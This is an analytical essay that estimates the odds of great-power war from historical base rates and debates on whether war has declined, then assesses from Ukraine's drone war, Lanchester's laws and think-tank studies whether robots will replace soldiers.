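Almost any list of great-power wars between 1815 and 1945 includes these six: the Crimean War, France against Austria in 1859, Prussia against Austria in 1866, France against Prussia in 1870, and the two world wars. That is about 4.6 wars a century. If Japan is counted as a great power from 1904, the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 and the Soviet-Japanese border war of 1939 raise the rate to about 6.

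A count that starts in 1500 gives a higher rate still, because Europe's great powers fought each other far more often in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Azar Gat points out in *Is War Declining* (2019) that the three longest periods of peace between modern great powers have all come since 1815; the third longest, from 1815 to 1854, lasted 39 years. Gat concludes that great powers became less warlike from 1815, well before nuclear weapons existed.

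Great powers have fought no wars against each other since 1945, or one if China was already a great power when it fought in Korea. China was poor and had just come out of a civil war, but it fought the United States to a stalemate. That is a fair argument for including it, even though it relied on Soviet weapons and American leaders held back.

In *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, Reiter (2020) describes a revised list of interstate wars that he built with two colleagues. The list also includes Soviet fighting in Korea and Chinese fighting in Vietnam. The Soviet pilots in Korea flew in secret, so their involvement fell just short of open war between great powers.

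### What a constant rate implies

In the simplest model, war has the same chance of starting every year, whatever happened the year before. If wars come at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of no wars in *t* years is e^(−*rt*).

If we assume two great-power wars a century, which fits the twentieth century if only the world wars count, then *r* is 0.02 a year, and over the 81 years since 1945 *rt* is 1.62. The chance of no great-power war in that time is e^(−1.62), or about 20%. The absence of one since 1945 is therefore weak evidence that anything has changed.

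For the next 50 years *rt* is 1, so the chance of no war is 37% and the chance of at least one is 63%. At half a war a century, the chance of at least one falls to 22%.

| Assumed great-power wars per century | Chance of none in the 81 years since 1945 | Chance of at least one in the next 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 22% |
| 1 | 44% | 39% |
| 2 | 20% | 63% |
| 4.6 (the rate from 1815 to 1945) | 2% | 90% |

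The bottom row complicates the argument because it gives only a 2% chance of 81 years without a great-power war if such wars had stayed as frequent as they were between 1815 and 1945. That is strong evidence against the older rate, though somewhat weaker than it looks, since people start the count in 1945 because an enormous war had just ended. Starting in 1953, for someone who counts Korea as a great-power war, raises the chance to 3%.

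The 81 years without a great-power war should also change the forecast of someone choosing between the lower rates. Suppose that in 1945 a forecaster gave equal odds to rates of half a war and two wars a century. A peace this long is 3.4 times as likely under the lower rate as under the higher one, so the forecaster should now give the lower rate a probability of about 77%. Averaging the chances of war under the two rates, with those weights, gives roughly a 32% chance of a great-power war in the next 50 years.

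### Pinker, and the trouble with enormous wars

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that nearly every kind of violence, from murder to war, has declined. His case about war rests mainly on the Long Peace since 1945 and the New Peace, his name for a further fall in violence after the Cold War (Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, *After the Hemoclysm*, 2023). He usually divides deaths by world population, because this approximates the risk to a randomly chosen person. He did not think the danger was over, and wrote that a war killing 100 million people was extremely unlikely but "not astronomically unlikely".

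People have taken long periods of peace for a trend before. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of prediction methods, quotes the English historian Henry Thomas Buckle, who was impressed in the 1850s that his country had "remained at peace for nearly forty years". The Crimean War had just ended that peace, and great powers fought three more wars by 1870. Reiter noted in 2020 that the world had gone seventeen years without a war between states, with the arguable exception of Russia and Ukraine, the first such stretch since before Napoleon. He left open whether it was a real trend. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine less than two years later.

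A few very large wars cause most war deaths, which makes the record hard to interpret statistically. To illustrate this, Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, imagines that Americans' heights followed the same kind of distribution, with the average height unchanged. One person would be as tall as the Empire State Building, and 180 million would be 17 cm tall. Someone walking past a line of these people could see a great many short ones and conclude that everyone is short.

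Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts from AD 1 to 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people, including civilians. They used statistical methods for rare extremes and capped a war's death toll at the world's population. They estimated that the true average death toll of a war is up to almost three times the average in the historical record, because the worst possible wars may not have happened yet.

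Past conflicts that killed at least 5 million people came 93 years apart on average, and the gaps typically differed from that average by 114 years. Sixty years without one is therefore little evidence that such conflicts have become less frequent. Even at a constant rate of one every 93 years, the chance of a gap of at least 60 years is about 52%.

Many of the old death tolls are guesses, so Cirillo and Taleb removed conflicts at random and tried both the lowest and the highest estimates. Their results barely changed. But adjusting the tolls to today's population makes the gaps between large wars much shorter. Conflicts on the scale of 5 million deaths then come only 35 years apart, which makes the quiet since 1945 look more unusual. In their abstract, Cirillo and Taleb write that their results contradict the Long Peace, but their evidence supports only the more cautious statement later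 in the paper, that the data are neither for nor against a change.

### Clauset's hundred years

Clauset, a computer scientist, first published his test in 2018. It used 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003, taken from the Correlates of War project, an American database of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the timing was consistent with a constant rate.

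He called a war large if it was in the top quarter by size, which meant at least 26,625 battle deaths. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years. Only five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

To test whether luck could explain the difference, Clauset simulated histories in which the odds of a war being large never change. He kept the year in which each war began, but gave each war a new size drawn at random from the real ones. Of these histories, 62% had a lull at least as long and as quiet as the one after 1940, but only 11% had a period like the violent years from 1914 to 1939, which had ten large wars.

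He then extended the simulation beyond 2003. If large wars continued at the slower post-war rate, the pattern would have to last about 100 more years to meet the usual statistical standard for a real change. With no large wars at all, it would take only a few decades less, and the war in Ukraine has already ruled that out. His model also gives a 43% chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War within a hundred years.

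We cannot tell from Clauset's data whether the world has become safer or has just been lucky, and he says explicitly that a moderate change may have happened. He also tested wars between all states, not only wars between great powers. Iran and Iraq fought a large war in the 1980s without any great power fighting another, so the Long Peace between great powers could be real even if large wars are as common as ever.

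### Braumoeller and the readiness to fight

Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, criticized Pinker's methods. He told 80,000 Hours that Pinker took one graph of declining war from an unpublished conference paper, and that it was the only one of the paper's six graphs to show a decline. Braumoeller's book *Only the Dead* (2019) examines how readily states fight when they have the chance.

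He counted how often states used force against each other and divided this by the number of pairs of states that could realistically fight. This leaves out pairs such as a small South American country and a small African one. He then compared the years before and after many possible turning points. For each turning point, he shuffled the data thousands of times to see how big a difference chance alone would produce.

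Braumoeller found turning points in the early 1850s and at the end of the Cold War, but no drop between 1945 and the Cold War's end. According to a passage from the book quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019), the median rate of starting conflicts quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, leaving aside jumps during the world wars, and then fell by more than half.

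A use of force can be quite minor, and if ten allies fight ten others, the database records a hundred separate uses. This makes the measure a better guide to how quarrelsome states are than to the odds of a catastrophic war. To estimate those odds, Braumoeller studied how wars grow. He estimated that a war that has killed 1,000 soldiers has about a 2% chance of becoming as deadly to combatants as the First World War, according to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019). He also calculated that if there are 50 wars in the next hundred years, there is a 13% chance that at least one kills more than 1% of humanity in battle.

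He attributes the variation to international order. Groups of states with shared rules, such as the Western liberal order, keep the peace among their members but raise the chance of war with other groups. If he is right, the peace in Western Europe is little evidence that the United States and China will avoid war.

### The studies that find a change

Several later studies support Pinker at least in part. *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) used almost the same wars as Clauset, 95 between 1816 and 2007, but modelled the sizes of all of them, not just the largest. It found that the sizes most probably changed in 1950. Nygård told Science Norway that wars after Korea have killed a quarter as many people as those before it. The date is uncertain, and his co-author Nils Lid Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that it could also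 be 1945 or the end of the Vietnam War.

In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) used a computer to search for breaks in the record without specifying their number or dates in advance. They first tested their methods on invented data with known breaks and chose two that worked well together. In the real data, including civil and colonial wars, they found breaks around 1910 and 1950, and less certain ones in the 1830s and 1994. These results fit a return to normal after forty unusually deadly years as well as they fit a new era of peace after 1950.

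Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, studied the risk of dying in battle. Spagat and colleagues, who include Van Weezel, report that he estimated a probability of at least 66% that this risk fell after 1947, which only mildly favours Pinker's view.

Spagat and colleagues think much of the debate has used the wrong list of wars. For most of the nineteenth century, the Correlates of War list of interstate wars includes only wars in which Britain or France recognised both sides as states. It therefore has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, and omits the Opium Wars in China. This makes the nineteenth century look too peaceful and hides any later decline. Spagat and colleagues instead used Project Mars, which covers 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011. It includes a war only if organised armies fought directly and lost at least 500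 soldiers, whether or not they belonged to recognised states.

Up to 1950 there were 1.34 such wars a year. At that rate, there would have been about 82 in the next 61 years, but there were only 49. If the rate had stayed the same, the chance of so few would be less than 1 in 10,000.

This is the best evidence that something changed, but it is weaker for larger wars, which matter most here. For wars that killed more than the median of 4,178 soldiers, the chance of so few after 1950 rises to about 3%. For the largest quarter of wars, Spagat and colleagues found no good evidence of a slowdown. They add that their test would probably miss one, since even for the larger half of wars it had less than a 50% chance of detecting a 30% drop. The comparison also depends on including the nineteenth century, when European empires were conquering much of the world. If the comparison uses only 1900–1950,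 the chance of so few wars after 1950 is 7%.

Together, these studies suggest that conventional wars became less frequent after about 1950, and may have become smaller. None can show whether the very largest wars became less likely. A forecaster could therefore justify a rate well below the one from 1815 to 1945, but not one close to zero.

### Record numbers of conflicts

The number of active conflicts has reached a record. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) in Sweden counts a state-based conflict when at least one side is a government and at least 25 people die in battle in a year. *Conflict Trends* (Rustad, 2025), a yearly overview from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), reported 61 in 2024, then the most since 1946. *UCDP* (2026) reported 65 in 2025. Thirteen of those caused at least 1,000 battle deaths in the year, which classes them as wars, and that was the most wars since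 1992. Conflicts between states rose from two in 2023 to eight in 2025, also a record.

Uppsala counted about 244,600 deaths from organised violence in 2025, compared with PRIO's figure of 188,000 for 2024. The abstract of Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, puts the 2025 total at more than 255,000, but Rustad's figures for each type of violence add up to about 244,000, so Uppsala's total is the better one. Rustad attributes about 153,000 deaths to state-based conflicts, 14,500 to fighting between armed groups without a government involved, and 76,500 to deliberate attacks on civilians.

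No two great powers fought each other openly in any of these conflicts. The count can rise while the great powers stay at peace with each other, because a conflict that kills 30 people adds as much to it as one that kills 90,000. Russia's war in Ukraine caused 62% of the battle deaths in 2025. The other 64 state-based conflicts averaged about 900 deaths each, and most stayed below the threshold for a war. One state can also add several conflicts to the total. The German broadcaster DW pointed out that Israel was fighting in Gaza, Syria, Lebanon and Iran, and against the Houthis in Yemen.

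Great powers that think a direct war would be too dangerous may turn to proxy wars instead, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in Angola. Fear of direct war can therefore keep the peace between great powers and lead to violence elsewhere.

More small wars could still raise the odds of a huge one. Braumoeller's 13% assumes 50 wars a century. If there were 100, and each was as likely as before to grow that large, the figure would be about 24%. The eight conflicts between states in 2025 do not show that wars are becoming more frequent, since Uppsala includes clashes far too small for Braumoeller's list of wars, and three years is a short time. If the number stays that high into the 2030s, that would be a good reason to raise the estimate.

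### When the technology is new

Clauset was puzzled that wars between states had occurred at such a steady rate since 1823. In that time the world's population grew enormously, dozens of new states appeared, and armies moved from muskets to missiles. A forecast that AI will transform the odds of war needs to explain why railways, machine guns and aircraft did not visibly change them.

Past changes in the rate of war may have been too small to detect in the record. Suppose AI doubles the rate of great-power war at the start of 2027, from half a war to one war a century. The chance of reaching the end of 2075 without such a war falls only from 78% to 61%, so 49 years without one would be weak evidence about whether AI had made the world more dangerous.

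Base rates have sometimes predicted war better than arguments from technology, and sometimes worse. By 1898, when Bloch published his forecast, great powers had fought four wars in 83 years. That rate implied about a 62% chance of another within twenty years, which predicted better than Bloch's hope that governments would give up war. In 1945, the record since 1815 implied a 90% chance of another great-power war within fifty years. Brodie ignored that record and reasoned from the atomic bomb. He came closer to the truth, unless Korea counts as a great-power war, in which case the war that the base rate predicted came within five years.

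A new weapon also makes much of the record less relevant. If nuclear weapons changed everything, only the last 81 years are useful history, with at most one great-power war in them, and even those years won't be useful if advanced AI changes everything again. The largest past wars are a poor guide to how bad the next one could be. Cirillo and Taleb found no conflict that killed more than 19% of the people alive at the time, but they point out that current weapons could kill everyone.

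The record is least useful for machine conflict, which may kill too few people to reach even Uppsala's threshold of 25 deaths a year. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal has argued that better military medicine already distorts records based on deaths. Soldiers who would once have died now survive, so a war can fall short of the 1,000 deaths that some lists require.

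## Judging whether robots will replace soldiers

No army has ever fought a war without soldiers, so there is no base rate for the claim that robots will replace them. The best evidence comes from Ukraine, where both sides have been shifting work from soldiers to machines since 2022. That evidence is easier to weigh one task at a time, because a machine that can hit a moving truck may be useless for searching a house.

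### Striking and scouting

Machines have taken over more of the killing than of any other military task. *Ukraine's Drone War* (Kasapoğlu, mid-2026), a study for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites estimates that drones caused 70–80% of casualties on both sides in 2025. Claims for 2026 are higher. Schmidt's figure for March was 96% of Russian casualties. In September Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said drones made over 95% of strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). According to Ukraine's defence ministry, Ukrainian drones killed or wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between January and late October (Rushton, 2026, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*).

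These 2026 figures come from one side in the war and probably overstate the drones' share. Drones film what they hit, unlike artillery shells, so any count that relies on video will miss some artillery hits. But even if the true share is nearer 80%, drones have become the deadliest weapon on this front.

Drones have also taken over much of the scouting. Kasapoğlu describes a no-man's-land about six miles deep on either side of the front, where drones watch almost everything that moves. In May 2025 a NATO exercise in Estonia brought together more than 16,000 troops and Ukrainian drone crews. An attacking force of several thousand moved as though parts of the battlefield were still hidden from view. The Ukrainians tracked it using Delta, their software for combining drone video and other reports.

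Soldiers can still hide, though. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, thinks bad weather, jamming and deception make a fully transparent battlefield unlikely.

### Supplying and evacuating

Ordinary trucks can no longer survive aerial drones near the front, so Ukrainian brigades send small uncrewed ground vehicles with food, water and ammunition. The vehicles completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January (Farrell, 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*). The vast majority were simple supply runs.

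*Наземні роботи виконали понад 200 тисяч фронтових місій* (2026), a Ukrainian news summary from h.ua, reports another record in November, with 31,769 ground-robot missions. That is about 1,060 a day, or between one and two for each mile of a front roughly 750 miles long. The total was only 1% higher than October's, after a year of very fast growth, but one month is too little to show that the growth has ended. Units have a reason to log as many missions as possible, because each one earns points they can spend on equipment, although specialists check the records.

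As defence minister, Fedorov wanted robots to do all frontline supply. Russia may be moving the other way. Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, and that these losses are forcing Russian troops and armour back into supply runs (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The Ukrainian General Staff's separate tally is 3,213 since 2022, so at least one count is wrong. If the claim about supply runs is true, an army that gives a job to robots may have to return it to soldiers when the robots run out.

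Robots are used far less for evacuation than for carrying cargo. Those belonging to Ukraine's National Guard had moved nearly 6,200 tonnes of cargo by early December but had carried only 499 soldiers to safety, h.ua reports. Badly wounded soldiers are harder to move than cargo because they usually need someone to stop the bleeding and lift them aboard.

### Taking and holding ground

Robots have captured positions without infantry beside them, but rarely. Besides the attack near Kharkiv in December 2024, Kasapoğlu mentions a Russian position that Ukrainian units reportedly seized in April 2026 with only air and ground drones. Russian drones defeated a larger assault, Axe (2026) reported in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*. He thinks the defeat won't matter much, because Ukraine is producing tens of thousands of these machines and a later attack could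 succeed. That is possible, but Russia can build more drones too.

Russia still attacks mainly with people, often sending groups of two to five soldiers to slip between Ukrainian positions. Russian military bloggers estimated that soldiers who reach certain parts of the front survive for 20 to 35 minutes on average, according to CBS News' *Some Russian soldiers last just minutes on front lines against Ukraine's drones*. Commanders who accept such losses evidently do not think they have a machine that can do the same job, though they may also simply value the machine more than the soldiers.

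On the defending side, the infantry line has become very thin. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, describes a Ukrainian front line that machines increasingly hold. Ukrainian positions are often 50 metres apart, with two or three soldiers in each. Kasapoğlu sets the resulting density beside those of earlier wars:

| Front | Soldiers per mile |
|---|---|
| Wellington's army at Waterloo, 1815 | 20,000 |
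| Boer defences in South Africa, 1899–1902 | 600–800 |
| Some battles of the Russo-Japanese War, 1904–05 | 8,000 |
| German army on the western front, 1915 | 3,500 |
| Ukrainian forward line, mid-2020s | 64–96 |

Front lines were thinning long before drones. Magazine rifles and good marksmanship let the Boers defend theirs with relatively few men. Armies spread out and moved people into artillery, transport and reserves rather than shrinking.

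The bottom row also exaggerates the change, because it counts only soldiers in forward positions, while the Waterloo figure includes reserves. At the bottom row's density, 750 miles of front would require about 48,000 to 72,000 soldiers. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy put Ukraine's whole force at 880,000 in January 2025, or nearly 1,200 per mile of front, though many of them serve far from it. Vladimir Putin said in September 2025 that Russia had more than 700,000 troops in the war zone.

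A shortage of soldiers also partly explains why Ukraine's line is thin. A contract that offers money to volunteers aged 18 to 24 has not attracted enough of them, and soldiers leave their units without permission. Kasapoğlu writes that drones make up for missing artillery, armour, aircraft and men. Ukrainian generals would probably use more infantry if they had it.

### Governing and commanding

Machines have made the least progress in governing people. Ukrainians told Hudson's researchers that Russian crews in Kherson train by hunting civilians with drones. Such attacks can terrorise a town, but people still have to run its police, schools and water supply and find out who is helping the other side. A common rule of thumb is that controlling a restive population takes about 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants, or 20,000 for a city of a million.

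Cameras and AI might reduce that number, but Xinjiang, in western China, suggests they may not bring it close to zero. The Chinese authorities recruited tens of thousands of extra police there while they built one of the world's most intrusive surveillance systems. An invader needs fewer people if it wants only empty land, or if it wants only to stop its enemy from using a strip of ground, which drones can already do.

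AI has taken over some of the staff work in military command. The US military struck more than 13,000 targets in its 2026 war with Iran and used AI to combine intelligence, rank targets and plan groups of strikes, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for replacing large headquarters with smaller ones that rely on AI.

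Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, says humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot and when. In *Stealth isn't Strategy*, Matisek (2026) doubts that this means much when software identifies thousands of targets, because operators may end up "rubber-stamping" recommendations they cannot properly check. An army could then have a human commander at every level and still leave most of the choices to software. Its headquarters would still need some officers, but fewer than before.

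### How many drones act alone

People still control most of these machines. Paul Scharre, a researcher who visited Ukrainian drone units in 2024, found that most drones were remotely piloted and therefore useless once the enemy cut the radio link (Scharre (2024), in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*). Two years later, Kasapoğlu finds that a human still flies or supervises most drones. AI helps with navigation, recognises objects in the video, or steers the drone over the last stretch after a pilot has picked the target. A drone that steers itself in this way is not an autonomous weapon, because a person has chosen its target.

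One exception is the V2U, a Russian drone that appears to choose targets with an onboard computer. Ukrainian military intelligence published details of it in 2025. Nobody outside the two armies can say how many such drones are flying, but they are clearly a small minority.

Drone operators count as combat troops, which matters a great deal for the forecast. Remote control moves soldiers away from the front but keeps them in the army. Ukraine's separate drone branch has grown to about 20,000 people. Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, grew from 1,450 people in 2025 to about 5,000 by spring 2026, with permission to expand to 9,000. So far drones have created jobs for soldiers, and they will start to remove jobs on a large scale only when one person can operate dozens of them.

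### The case for mass

RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) makes the best argument that machines will take over much more. It examines quantity versus quality, hiding versus finding, central versus local command, and cyber attack versus cyber defence. It advises the US military to use AI for mass, deception, local initiative and resistance to hacking.

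Their argument about quantity starts with the lower price of uncrewed aircraft, which need no cockpit, ejection seat or pilot training and can be stored for years like missiles. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won*, the RAND researchers estimate that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. They calculate that 950 simpler aircraft would beat 300 excellent ones with a nine-to-one advantage in lethality.

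If each of the 300 cost as much as a J-20, the 950 together cost as much as about 202 J-20s. The winning side would then have spent about a third less. In the past, a side that relied on numbers usually had to spend more to overcome better weapons.

Something similar has already happened in air defence. Kasapoğlu puts the price of a Shahed, the Iranian-designed drone that Russia fires at Ukrainian cities, at $20,000 to $30,000, while the most expensive Patriot interceptor costs about $3.7 million. According to a commentary from RUSI, a British defence institute, the United States used up about half its Patriot missiles in the Iran war and will need four to five years to replace them.

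Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, also at RAND, think that cheap, expendable machines could let American forces defeat a major power with larger forces (*Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, 2026). But the other side can buy cheap machines too, and if numbers decide the next war, it isn't obvious that the United States would have more. China controls 80–90% of the world drone market and makes most of the parts in Western drones. RUSI reports that Ukraine built around 4 million drones and robots in a year, while the Pentagon's drone programme had received fewer than 3,000 of the 22,320 it had ordered by mid-2026.

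### Lanchester's square law

The 950 aircraft win because of an equation that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out during the First World War. Let A and B be the numbers of aircraft still flying on each side. Each aircraft on side A destroys enemies at a rate *a*, and each one on side B at a rate *b*. In every short interval:

- side A loses *b*B aircraft, because all of B's aircraft are shooting
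- side B loses *a*A aircraft

When a number A falls by a small amount, its square falls by about 2A times that amount. So *a*A² falls by 2*a*A × *b*B, and *b*B² falls by 2*b*B × *a*A. The two amounts are equal, so the difference between *a*A² and *b*B² stays constant throughout the battle. Whichever side starts with the larger value will still have aircraft when the other has none. Doubling the quality of each aircraft doubles a side's strength, but doubling the number quadruples it.

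With *a* = 9 and *b* = 1, the 300 advanced aircraft have a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000. The 950 simple aircraft have a strength of 950² = 902,500, so they win with about 304 left.

Lanchester also had a linear law, for battles in which a larger force can't concentrate more fire on each opponent. If the aircraft fight one-on-one, the side with worse aircraft loses nine for every one it destroys. It can send in more, but only one can fight each opponent at a time. The strengths to compare are then *a*A and *b*B, or 9 × 300 = 2,700 against 950, so the side with 300 aircraft wins easily.

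| Assumption | 300 advanced aircraft | Simple aircraft | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square law, 950 simple aircraft | 810,000 | 902,500 | Simple side wins with about 304 left |
| Square law, only 850 reach the battle | 810,000 | 722,500 | Advanced side wins with about 99 left |
| Square law, lethality advantage of 11 to 1 | 990,000 | 902,500 | Advanced side wins with about 89 left |
| Linear law, 950 simple aircraft | 2,700 | 950 | Advanced side wins with about 194 left |

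In the square law, a nine-to-one advantage means that each advanced aircraft destroys enemies nine times as fast as each simple one does. ScienceBlog instead describes aircraft that can kill nine enemies for each one they lose. If they did so throughout the battle, 300 of them could destroy 2,700 opponents and would win, as under the linear law. In the RAND example, the advanced aircraft are so heavily outnumbered that they destroy only about 646 simple aircraft while losing 300, or about 2.2 for each one lost.

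The square law applies when everyone can see and attack any enemy, and can switch targets as soon as one is destroyed. The linear law fits duels. It also fits artillery firing into an area without seeing its targets, because the number of hits then depends on how many enemies are in the area as well as how many guns are firing.

Records of air combat in the Battle of Britain, the Pacific war and Korea do not show the advantage from massing aircraft that the square law predicts, probably in part because pilots could not all find the enemy and attack at once. The RAND result depends heavily on the square law. If strength rose with the number of aircraft to the power 1.9 instead of 2, the 300 would win narrowly.

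A defender of the RAND case could reply that old air battles are a poor guide to networked drones. Drones that share everything they see can all attack the same target and then move on together, as the square law requires. But they need working radio links. An enemy who jams those links forces the drones to fight separately, which moves the battle towards the linear law, where quality counts for more.

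The nine-to-one figure also rests on a single pair of aircraft. The RAND researchers take it from the German Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, against the American P-51D Mustang in 1945, and suggest that no side is likely to do much better against a serious rival. One comparison is thin evidence for a limit that is supposed to hold in 2050, especially if one side's AI is years ahead of the other's.

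### Missiles, salvos and moving targets

Lanchester assumed a steady stream of fire. Davis thinks drones behave more like missiles, which arrive in salvos and which defenders can shoot down. The American naval officer Wayne Hughes developed equations for this case. In them, the number of ships a salvo sinks is the number of missiles on target that the defenders fail to stop, divided by the number of hits needed to sink one ship.

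Suppose ten ships can each stop three missiles, and two hits sink a ship. Together they can stop a salvo of 30, but a salvo of 50 gets 20 missiles through and sinks all ten. A weaker force that fires first can therefore destroy a stronger one, and crowding ships together is dangerous.

Davis uses both models to describe land war. Troops have to spread out while enemy drones can reach them, gather quickly to take an objective, then spread out again. The attacker needs mass to capture and hold a place, but mass attracts drones. More drones don't solve this problem, because both sides have them. Expendable robots would be a natural answer, but an early attempt, the attack by 28 robots in November 2026, failed.

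Kasapoğlu's more basic objection is that all such equations give each weapon a fixed value, whereas a drone's value changes with the skill of its operator, the terrain, the jamming and the latest software on both sides. Analysts can use the equations to find out which assumption a forecast depends on, but not to predict who will win.

### Deception, local command and hacking

The RAND researchers expect AI to help the hiding side more than people usually assume. They describe "fog of war machines", software that would direct decoys, send fake radio traffic and move troops when no satellite is overhead. The searching side has to combine reports from many sensors into one picture, which is an NP-hard problem, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

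NP-hard problems often have good approximate solutions, so this does not show that the hider will win. Their simpler point, that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it doesn't have, is more convincing. The effect on soldiers is unclear. Good deception would let infantry survive near the front again, but it would also lead an army of robots to waste its ammunition on inflatable tanks.

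They expect mission command, the compromise Western armies use today, to survive. Under it, senior officers set the aim and local units decide how to reach it. AI could help both, but a unit at the front will still know things that headquarters does not. The local decision-maker could be a machine, however. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) questions whether all the principles of mission command can apply to machines, since those principles depend on leadership and trust as well as information.

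The researchers are fairly hopeful about defence against hacking, because AI could help programmers write software with fewer flaws. They also warn that an enemy who takes over the AI guarding a network gains access to the whole network. The risk of hacking is a good reason to keep some soldiers even if robots fight better, since thousands of identical machines can share one flaw, and an enemy who finds it may be able to stop them all at once.

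### Jamming, spare parts and the Pacific

Jamming is the oldest objection to drones, and engineers have partly overcome it with fibre-optic cables and with software that completes an attack after the link fails. But an onboard computer needs power. Davis calculates that a small drone carrying a top-end AI chip and a spare battery could compute for about ten seconds. The V2U drone uses a much smaller chip. Simple target recognition is already practical on a cheap drone, but AI that could assess a confusing situation will need better batteries or more efficient chips.

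Matisek argues for a "dirty mix" of people and robots because people are harder to trick and can improvise when communications fail. He also points out that a drone design that works one week may be useless the next. Someone has to notice the problem, work out the cause and change the design. AI may eventually do much of this, since it is already good at finding faults and rewriting software, but it can't yet make physical changes in the field, such as soldering on a new antenna.

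Distance is harder to fix. The small drones that do most of the killing in Ukraine usually fly less than 25 miles. Ukraine's uncrewed boats travelled farther, but they could still get from Odesa to Sevastopol in under 12 hours. The American island of Guam is about 1,700 miles from Taiwan, while mainland China is only about 100 miles away. *No Dominant Strategy*, from CSBA, another Washington think tank, modelled American uncrewed combat aircraft during an attempted Chinese invasion in the early to mid-2030s and compared 15 ways of basing them. Basing matters a lot because aircraft that are refuelling or on their way to the fight do not count in Lanchester's equations. If just 100 of the 950 simple aircraft are away from the fight, their side loses.

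Larger aircraft and ships can carry small drones across an ocean, but these carriers cost more and are fewer, which removes some of the advantage of having large numbers of cheap drones. In a war over Taiwan, cheap drones would favor China because it is closer to the island.

### Whether war is too disorderly for AI

A deeper objection is that war lacks the order that makes AI work well in business. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, treats AI as a way of making predictions with little effort. Predictions are useful only with good data and someone to judge what is worth doing. Companies have both, thanks to common standards, enforceable contracts and customers whose behavior changes little from day to day. In war, the enemy hides or falsifies the data, and people on the same side disagree about their goals.

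The article lists eight conditions that make a task suitable for machine learning, including large sets of examples, clear goals, quick feedback and a problem that does not change rapidly. War fits nearly all of these conditions poorly. The exception is tolerance for error, since armies make mistakes all the time, but that tolerance does not extend to nuclear weapons.

It also recalls David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in 1985 from a panel on Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield. Parnas argued that nobody could trust the software because nobody could test it in a real nuclear attack, and he correctly predicted that twenty years of research would not change that.

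Ukraine is the obvious counterexample, because its army has built the kind of institution the article says war lacks, and did so during the fighting. Crews log missions in Delta, specialists check them, and units that do well get points to exchange for better equipment. This produces clear goals, quick feedback and an enormous collection of labelled video, which Ukraine decided in early 2026 to share with its partners for training AI. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, also treats Ukraine as a distinct wartime system for adopting AI, and thinks institutions hold the United States back more than technology does.

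Parts of the article are also out of date. It dismissed artificial general intelligence as science fiction and described long chains of reasoning as unsuitable for AI, but AI now helps military staffs plan campaigns.

But Ukraine may be an unusually easy case. The front has moved slowly for years, so recent video is a fairly good guide to what the next targets will look like. Even there, software trained on older pictures does worse as Russian crews keep adding cages and camouflage to their vehicles. The opening week of a war between the United States and China would offer far less relevant data. More video also wouldn't settle moral judgments, such as how many lives to risk for a hill.

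The article's most useful idea for this forecast is that new machines often increase the demand for other work. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more butter, and the spread of cars created demand for roads, garages and mechanics. The growth of Rubicon fits this pattern. Whether the pattern continues depends on how much of the new work AI can also do, and over fifty years AI could become able to do most of it.

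### What would count as obsolete

David Petraeus, the retired general and former CIA director, expects "the beginning of autonomous systems of autonomous systems" and AI staff officers by 2030, according to TechSpot's *Former CIA chief says AI could begin directing battlefield weapons by 2030*. Sensors would send data to a central system that directs weapons with little or no human involvement.

The predicted direction is plausible, but a single prototype would count as a beginning. A better forecast would be that by the end of 2030 some army will have fought for a full day with at least 100 machines that chose their own targets. Petraeus also expected Ukraine to use more autonomous systems by the end of 2026, which is almost certainly true but hard to measure.

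Zelenskyy's promise of 50,000 ground robots for the army in 2026 is easier to check. Fedorov's goal of fully robotic frontline supply would be too, but he gave no date. None of the three would make soldiers obsolete, because an army could meet them all and still need hundreds of thousands of people to fly, repair, guard and command, and to occupy any territory the robots had won. Kasapoğlu expects human factors to remain part of military calculations for decades.

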